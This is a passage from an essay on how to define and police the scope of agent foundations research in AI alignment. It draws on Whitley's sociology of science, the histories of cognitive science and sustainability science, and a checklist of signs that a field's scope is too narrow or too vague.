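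Cooperative game theory needs a similar distinction between papers. A formula for dividing profits among allies doesn't help answer the questions about agency. A theorem would help answer question 2 if it showed when a coalition holds together so firmly that its shared goal predicts its actions better than its members' own goals do. Such a theorem might even help with the July attack on Hugging Face, where it was unclear whether to count 700 agents or one. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, the work falls under question 3, and there is a good case for including it under the narrow definition too.

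Many engineers and computer scientists are now developing theories of AI agents, so this case will probably matter most in practice. The American Institute of Mathematics' *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments* announced a workshop for September and October 2026 on robustness, equilibrium analysis and control theory. It uses "misalignment" for what happens when algorithms trained on fixed benchmarks are used in a changing world. That is a real problem, but an algorithm can fail this way without having a goal of its own.

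The workshop *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* (FAST), held in January 2026, is closer to agent foundations. Its organisers argue that AI agents built on language models resemble neither the rational players of economic theory nor the humans studied in social science. They invited papers on definitions of agency, which would be inside the field, and on benchmarks for monitoring risks, most of which would be outside it. An editor who included or excluded the whole workshop because of its title would misclassify many of the papers.

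### Admitting people

Conference organisers mostly choose people, who are harder to classify than theorems because one person can work on several agendas. Arb Research, for example, lists Abram Demski under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Sam Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions.

Past work is also an incomplete guide to whether a person fits a definition. Eunice Yiu, an invited speaker at FAST, studies how children build causal models from a few observations. Most of that research would be developmental psychology under any of the definitions. But if someone with her background studied how children infer another person's goal from a handful of actions, and whether a machine could do the same, they would be working on question 2.

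A conference organiser can ask each applicant which of the field's questions they hope to help answer and what they could offer the other attendees. This is fairer to outsiders than counting their papers on agent foundations. But answers are easier to fake than a publication record, so a short example of the proposed work would help.

Iliad selects people differently for its own courses and fellowships, choosing applicants by "estimated mathematical strength", according to its announcement of programmes for autumn 2026. The bar may be lower than this sounds. When someone with two calculus courses, some probability and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis asked about the first course, Iliad replied that that background would probably have been enough for the April group. A mathematically minded biologist could get in, but good fieldwork alone would not be enough.

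### Keeping the approaches in contact

Admitting a biologist and a logician to the same field achieves little if they never understand each other. People have tried or proposed several ways to bring different approaches together, but there is little evidence about how well they work.

The simplest approach is to write down shared problems before anyone meets. The American Institute of Mathematics invites workshop participants to suggest open problems in advance and posts them on the workshop's website. Some should be specific enough to make progress on within the week, while others can be more ambitious. The opening lectures then cover the background needed for particular problems. A workshop on agent foundations could post the mouse and the reversible floor as one of its specific problems and ask each group to bring its answer.

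A taxonomy of "agent" would help for the same reason. The reader who proposed one to the Proceedings had grown frustrated with conversations in which people used the word differently. To be useful, the taxonomy would have to record more than the wording of each definition. It could also show how each definition settles the four choices that Abel and colleagues identified, and whether it counts a few standard cases, such as a thermostat, a company and a chess program, as agents. Two researchers could then see whether they disagreed about how a thermostat works or were only using "agent" differently.

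Peer review can also make people read work from outside their own approach, though this can go wrong, as it did with the first issue of the Proceedings. The editors randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed subjects they didn't know. The issue took more than eight months to appear, and the editors thought it should have taken no more than two.

For the second issue, ILIAD planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one. A reviewer would also receive about $100 for writing a second abstract, the one they wished they had read before starting the paper. That could be a cheap way to explain papers to researchers who use other methods. If a logician reviewed a paper on causal graphs, other logicians could use the second abstract to decide whether to read the rest.

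Courses take more effort. Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement* advertised an early example, a six-week online course in mathematical alignment requiring four hours a week. It covered the first part of a route from classical learning theory to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. A course like this prepares people to use one approach, and they may finish it knowing little about the others.

The Iliad Intensive covers a much wider range of topics. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, the Intensive and a three-month research fellowship grew out of a pilot residency that Iliad ran with another organisation, PIBBSS. The first Intensive took place in London in April 2026, with 16 students chosen from 40 applicants. Iliad planned 20 one-day modules in five clusters, with about six and a half hours of learning a day.

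In the course's published materials, "Agent Foundations" is one module in the "Agency" cluster, alongside reinforcement learning, idealised agency and world models. Lang and colleagues describe its content as mostly MIRI's topics: Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction and decision theory, with some thermodynamics. Natural abstractions is in the interpretability cluster, and singular learning theory is in the learning cluster. The course therefore uses the name narrowly while teaching much of what a broader definition would include. Students spend a day on each approach and learn at least to recognise its vocabulary.

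The boundaries in the course aren't fixed either. Reward learning (inferring what people want from their behaviour) was in the agency cluster in the original plan but in the alignment cluster in the published materials.

Lang and colleagues report that participants generally liked the course and recommended it, but that the quality of teaching varied and the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. These findings don't show whether students from different backgrounds went on to work together, and it is too soon to expect much evidence of this.

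Publishing the materials has already produced one useful argument. A section on coherence arguments stated that any agent which reliably avoids certain losing trades must behave as if it had a utility function. A commenter who had written against this claim was surprised to see it there without a reference to the criticism. The same course includes a module on what happens without some of the usual axioms about preferences, so its authors clearly knew the matter was complicated. But students who read only the disputed passage could take an open question for a settled one, and an outside specialist pointed this out.

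MacDermott's proposed "Reverse MATS" would bring approaches together more directly by pairing senior outsiders with junior alignment researchers. In MATS's ordinary programme, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for another 6 to 12 months. Their mentors usually know both the methods and the problem, so fellows learn to do what their mentors can already do.

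In the reverse version, MacDermott's information theorist would know the methods but would still need to learn which problems mattered and why earlier attempts had failed. The junior researcher would know all of that but would need to learn the methods.

A professor may not have 12 free weeks, and may find it awkward to take direction from someone half her age. The junior researcher may not know enough information theory to tell whether her idea is promising or just familiar to her. Both will be tempted to choose a problem that suits the professor's existing methods, even if it has little to do with agents.

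Nobody seems to have published results from a programme of this kind. There is some encouraging evidence for ordinary mentoring, though it comes from people with an interest in promoting it. Turner and Cloud invite applications to Team Shard, their mentoring group within MATS, in *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, and report that many former mentees now have influential jobs. Cloud was a MATS fellow before becoming a mentor himself. This suggests that ordinary mentoring can produce people who continue an approach, but it doesn't show whether reversing the roles would connect two approaches.

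A funder could find out fairly cheaply by paying five pairs to work together for a month. At the end, each pair would write a page stating one problem in words both their communities could understand. If the funder showed the pages to other researchers from each side, and neither side wanted to work on any of the problems, there would be little reason to pay for the full 12 weeks.

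## Recognising a scope that is too narrow or too vague

A definition can sort nine borderline cases sensibly and still damage a field over ten years of use. The people applying it may be slow to notice the damage, especially if the definition is too narrow.

Scopes tend to narrow through habit. A small group picks a list of problems that suit its tools, teaches newcomers from it and reviews their papers. A biologist who sees nothing on the list she could work on never submits anything, so the editor doesn't find out that the list put her off. This loss of potential contributors can go unnoticed until the group breaks up, as MIRI's team did in 2024, and somebody asks who else could carry on the work.

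A scope becomes vague through a series of small exceptions. An editor accepts a paper on how an agent's goals change, then one on how agents with fixed goals bargain, then one on drivers bargaining over a merging lane, and eventually one on motorway design. Each paper resembles the one before it, so there is no obvious place to stop. A scope that is too vague is easier to spot than one that is too narrow, because the papers are all in the journal and readers can notice that they skip most of them. It is also harmful in a small field. In the illustration with thirty researchers, diverting ten of them was enough to cancel the benefit of a second method.

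### Whitley's two variables

In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), the sociologist Richard Whitley compared sciences using two variables that help to describe scopes that are too narrow or too vague.

Task uncertainty is how unsure researchers are about what to work on and what their results mean. Whitley divided it into technical uncertainty, about whether the field's techniques give reliable results, and strategic uncertainty, about which problems matter. Mutual dependence is how much researchers need one another to make a contribution that counts. They may need to use colleagues' results and procedures (which Whitley called functional dependence), and they may also need to persuade colleagues that their problem is important (strategic dependence).

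Physicists after the Second World War had low uncertainty and high dependence. Researchers in management studies had the reverse, and Whitley called their field a "fragmented adhocracy". A management researcher could work for years on a problem she had chosen without using anyone else's findings or having to convince many people that it mattered.

Task uncertainty is high in agent foundations. The three lists of its questions share only one clear topic, and Dewey and MIRI's researchers disagreed widely about whether HRAD would help. A competent reader can check a proof, which lowers the uncertainty in one respect, but checking whether the theorem describes any real agent is much harder.

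Functional dependence is low between approaches and higher within them. Orseau and colleagues didn't need logical induction to compare agents with devices. But MEG shares two authors with the causal test, and the theorem that general agents contain world models followed an earlier theorem by one of the same people. Strategic dependence is probably high. The field has few funders and its main conference has 35 places, so a researcher whose work a handful of people find uninteresting has few alternatives.

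Whitley described some older fields in this position, such as British social anthropology, as "polycentric oligarchies". In these fields, the leaders of a few schools decide what is important, and the schools make little use of each other's results. If this roughly describes agent foundations, a vaguer scope would make it more like management studies, since newcomers would have even less reason to use anyone's results. A narrow list would reduce uncertainty about which tasks matter, but only by agreement, without anyone having learned which ones do.

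This placement is a judgment, since no one has measured either variable for agent foundations. Researchers have measured something similar in two much larger fields defined by their questions.

### How psychologists came to dominate cognitive science

Cognitive science is the closest precedent. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) quotes a 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation that credits "a common research objective" with creating the field. The objective was to discover how the mind represents and computes things, and how the brain makes this possible. The report named six contributing disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology.

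Four decades later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, investigated whether those disciplines had become one field. They used four indicators:

- the affiliations of people who published in the journal *Cognitive Science*
- the journals that it cited and that cited it in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the subjects in which members of cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates
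- the courses that North American universities required for a degree in cognitive science

"What happened to cognitive science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent interdisciplinary field. Psychology had largely absorbed it in the published literature, and universities showed a "striking lack of curricular consensus".

Gentner agreed about psychology and added some figures. Its share of the journal's authors rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also cites a count of submissions by Cooper, in which psychology's share was 78.0% in 2002–2006 and 70.7% in 2015–2019. Over a similar period, artificial intelligence and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because authors could list more than one field.)

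Gentner didn't accept that the lack of a single theory was a failure, or that the founders had wanted one. When she asked two of them, Don Norman replied that he had never expected a single coherent view of cognition, and Allan Collins said they had just wanted a journal about how related subjects interacted. Their answers are some evidence of what the founders wanted, but they came forty years later, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with her question.

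Her better argument is that an early consensus would have excluded important work. Cognitive scientists at first assumed that the mind works with symbols, much as a logician does. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled thought with artificial neural networks, challenged this, and both sides published scathing attacks. But the journal and the conference accepted connectionist work, and the field broadened its idea of a mental representation. A journal that had defined cognitive science as the study of symbolic reasoning would have rejected some of the most influential work of the next thirty years.

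In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) criticised how Núñez and colleagues analysed citations. They had used hierarchical clustering, which pairs the most similar journals and then merges groups until they form a tree. Each journal can occupy only one branch, so the method handles journals with links to several disciplines badly. Most contributors to *Cognitive Science* trained in psychology and cite what they know, which also makes the journal look like a branch of psychology. Even so, Schunn thought the clusters showed the core cognitive science journals moving closer together and further from traditional cognitive psychology.

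He also doubted that a shared curriculum was a fair test. Psychologists still disagree about the main cause of forgetting, one of the first things they studied, yet few people conclude that psychology isn't a field. Differences between departments could even be useful, just as a mix of crops protects a region from a single blight.

McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, also rejected the criteria and described the field as thriving. According to *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, the field is alive and well but has not followed the path its founders expected. Most of these critics were cognitive scientists writing in a journal of the Cognitive Science Society, so they had an obvious interest in the answer.

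Both sides accept that psychology became dominant, which is the most useful finding for anyone who defines a field by its questions. The official question hardly changed between 1978 and 2019. The field narrowed anyway, because psychologists submitted more papers and reviewed them by psychologists' standards. Gentner complains of reviewers who wanted an experiment on human subjects in every paper, even one that presented a computer simulation.

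Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, argues that cognitive science does have a coherent subject, and that agents with goals are central to it. He wants to explain why such systems tend to have perception, memory, planning and communication together. An editor who defined agent foundations as the study of "agents that have goals" could not distinguish it from Goldstone's version of cognitive science, which is one more reason to write more specific questions.

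### How sustainability scientists became connected

Sustainability science took its problems from outside the universities. Its researchers study how societies can meet people's needs without exhausting what later generations will depend on. In *Evolution and structure of sustainability science* (2011), Bettencourt and Kaur asked whether the many disciplines involved had produced a single field.

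They collected about 20,000 papers by 37,000 authors, published between 1974 and 2010, and recorded who had written with whom. The number of authors had doubled every 8.3 years, according to Indiana University's press release, *After 25 years, sustainability is a growing science that's here to stay* (2011). Social scientists produced 34% of the work, biologists 23.3% and engineers 21.6%, so no discipline had a majority.

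The main evidence offered for unity was the network of co-authors. At first it consisted of many small, separate groups. Around 2000, most of the authors joined one large group, which network scientists call a giant component, where a chain of joint papers connects any two people.

Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, explain the change mathematically and compare the field with six others. If N is the number of authors and E the number of co-author links between them, the data fit

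E = cN^α

where c and α are constants for each field. If α is 1, the number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is larger than 1, authors become better connected. In sustainability science α was 1.27, so each doubling of the number of authors multiplied the links by 2^1.27, or about 2.4, and gave the average author about 21% more of them. In earlier work, they had found only one field with an α consistent with 1. It was cold fusion.

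When a field has enough co-authorship links per author, its separate groups merge quite suddenly. Sustainability science had about 5,050 authors when this happened. The theory of cosmological inflation, whose authors have similar training, had only 121. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that the merger occurs when researchers come to share questions, concepts and methods. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the network shows only who wrote papers together.

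Hurt, Harley and Clark (2020), in *Supplemental Materials*, thought Bettencourt and Kaur had announced unity too early. They found that many of the research programmes behind sustainability science were still fairly isolated and "only now beginning to collaborate". They also criticised the usual way of finding the papers, by searching for words like "sustainable". Such searches return papers on a "sustainable sales strategy" and miss about a third of the relevant work because it doesn't use the word.

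Hurt and colleagues instead wrote a separate search for each programme, read the 100 most recent results and adjusted the search until fewer than a tenth were irrelevant. They admit that judging relevance was subjective. They thought the programmes had been converging, but *A Framework for Research in Sustainability Science* (2025) still calls the field "somewhat fragmented" into programmes with their own terminology, frameworks and favourite case studies.

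### What differed between the two fields

The two studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different tests. One looked for a giant component, a large group of researchers linked by co-authorship. A single paper by an ecologist and an economist can link a hundred ecologists to a hundred economists who have never read each other's work. Núñez and colleagues looked for a balance of disciplines and a shared curriculum, which are much harder to achieve. Cognitive scientists might well form a giant component too, and the programmes that Hurt and colleagues describe might have failed to agree on a curriculum.

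Cognitive science and sustainability science do seem to have differed in their balance of disciplines. Psychologists were asking how the mind works long before anyone founded cognitive science, so they could join the new field without changing what they did. No discipline had the same claim to sustainability. For example, a biologist who can say how many fish a lake supports still needs someone who understands why the villagers overfish it.

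Demand from governments and companies for answers about sustainability may also have helped, by bringing together researchers who would never have chosen each other as colleagues. Washington, DC, produced the most publications on the subject, ahead of Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. Still, Bettencourt said in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory newsletter that nobody knew whether the field would solve the problems it was trying to address.

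AI alignment could provide a similar demand for agent foundations, which is a reason to use alignment to choose the field's leading questions. Agent foundations also risks being taken over by one discipline. Far more people build AI agents than prove theorems about them, so a field that admitted all work on agents could become a branch of AI engineering within a few years, just as cognitive science moved towards psychology.

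Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Agent foundations is also far smaller than either field, and its researchers publish much of their work as online posts that bibliographic databases may not include. In such a small field, a giant component is poor evidence of health, because four people at one institute who all write together are perfectly connected but may share the same blind spot.

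### The record of agent foundations

One researcher tried to write a comprehensive review of the agent foundations literature but gave up because the work was so hard to categorise. The researcher posted the unfinished summaries online, hoping that someone else would write a proper overview.

The researcher planned to separate normative work, on what principles an ideal agent should follow, from descriptive work, on what real agents tend to be like. The researcher then divided the normative half into the four problems of "Embedded Agency" and the descriptive half into five other problems, such as how an agent relates to the smaller agents inside it.

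Some results can be used both normatively and predictively. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap to an option it prefers, and can end up with the option it started with and less money. A theorem that agents ought to avoid this is normative. But if a training process removes agents that lose money, nearly the same theorem becomes a prediction about which agents will survive.

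Causal models also appeared in two places, because two groups use them in opposite directions. The causal incentives researchers start with a diagram that already marks an agent's decisions and goals. John Wentworth starts with a low-level description of the world and tries to find the decisions and goals in it.

One person's abandoned draft is weak evidence that the field is too vague, since surveys are hard to write in any subject and other people have sorted the same work for courses and conferences. But the draft does show a difficulty with defining the field by its questions. Sorting by method would have been easier, but the researcher was trying to sort by problem, as an editor with a list of leading questions has to do every week. Letting a paper count under several questions would help, because editors only need to know whether it belongs under at least one.

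In the dialogue with Ammann and MacDermott, Gietelink Oldenziel gave two warnings that bear on scope. He thought promising young people in alignment were spending much of their energy reinventing the wheel. He also described researchers who say they care about alignment but use it as "a vague buzzword" for whatever they were already interested in. He considered this almost as harmful as recruits leaving to make AI more capable.

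He gave no examples or figures for either problem, and he was talking about alignment as a whole. Both are plausible. The buzzword problem is a symptom of vagueness, because nobody can misuse a label that excludes their work, while reinvention can come from a scope that is either too narrow or too vague. People in a narrow field may never read economics and so rediscover what economists proved decades ago, and those in a vague one may repeat a colleague's proof from last year because it used a vocabulary they don't know.

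Gietelink Oldenziel's safeguard could make a field narrower. He looks for recruits who take alignment seriously, who believe that it needs theoretical progress, and who accept the importance of large language models and are interested in how deep learning works in practice. These are sensible criteria for choosing colleagues, but a conference that applied all three would include few people who would argue that experiments are enough or that today's models are a dead end. Its attendees might then treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

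A fixed list of problems can have a similar effect, because newcomers also learn the assumptions in its examples. Someone who first learns decision theory through a program that can read its own source code may keep thinking of agents as programs of that kind, though animals and trained networks have nothing quite like source code to read. Another newcomer who learned from the same list would be unlikely to point this out.

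Measurements could show whether a field's scope is too narrow or too vague. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected a large set of papers and posts for *Researching Alignment Research* and used software to group them by textual similarity. They named the five resulting clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Theoretical work on agents was therefore distinctive enough for software to separate much of it from the rest. One would expect this of a coherent field, but also of a closed circle with its own jargon.

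Their clusters describe alignment research as it was before ChatGPT. Comparing them with Arb Research's 2025 review can't show whether approaches have moved closer together, because the review's editors sorted the work by judgment. Finding out would require running the same clustering on recent work. The searches for that work would need as much care as Hurt and colleagues took with theirs, since "agent" turns up in papers about estate agents and cleaning agents, and many relevant papers never mention "agent foundations".

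### A checklist of signs

Citations are easier to count than ideas, but the count needs a baseline. Suppose three methods account for 50%, 30% and 20% of a field's papers. If authors paid no attention to method when they chose what to cite, the share of citations that crossed from one method to another would be

1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62

If an editor checks 100 citations and finds that six cross between methods, that is about a tenth of what chance would produce. In a field where one method accounts for 80% of papers and another for 20%, chance would produce only 32 crossings, so six would be about a fifth of that. This calculation partly answers Schunn's objection, because it allows for the fact that people who use the most common method have more papers using that method to cite.

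An argument that would fail without another group's result is a better sign of mutual dependence than a citation, since some citations are made only out of politeness. An editor can look for such arguments by reading twenty papers or by asking their authors.

A submission that no reviewer can judge is the hardest sign to interpret. It may mean that the scope has become too vague, or that the author belongs to one of the small specialist groups that Gietelink Oldenziel wants funders to bet on. Such a group may have nothing finished to show because it has solved three parts of a problem and is stuck on the fourth. But he admits that some people who claim deep expertise are frauds or mistaken. Before rejecting such a paper, an editor could ask the author to solve one small example that people outside the group understand.

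The field produces only a few dozen papers a year, so any of these signs can appear by chance, and looking at three years together is safer.

| Failure | Sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Most authors have studied or published with the editors | Invite papers on one leading question from a discipline that is missing |
| Too narrow | Reviewers object to a paper's method without saying what is wrong with its answer | Add reviewers who use that method, and ask all reviewers to judge the answer |
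| Too narrow | Nobody outside the founding group uses its results | Ask authors to restate each main result without their formalism and apply it to a shared example |
| Too narrow | The list of questions hasn't changed in five years, and neither have the answers | Ask outsiders which questions they would reword, replace or drop |
| Too vague | Citations between methods are far below chance, and no group's argument depends on another's result | Set one problem for several groups, and separate them if they still have nothing to exchange |
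| Too vague | No reviewer can judge a submission, even after the author has tried a small example | Ask which leading question it answers and what would count as a partial answer. If there is no reply to either, return it |
| Too vague | "Agent" or "alignment" appears only in the introduction and conclusion | Delete the word and see whether the argument changes. If it doesn't, suggest another journal |
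| Either | Two groups publish the same result in different vocabularies | Pay someone who knows both to write a short guide, and include older work from other disciplines |
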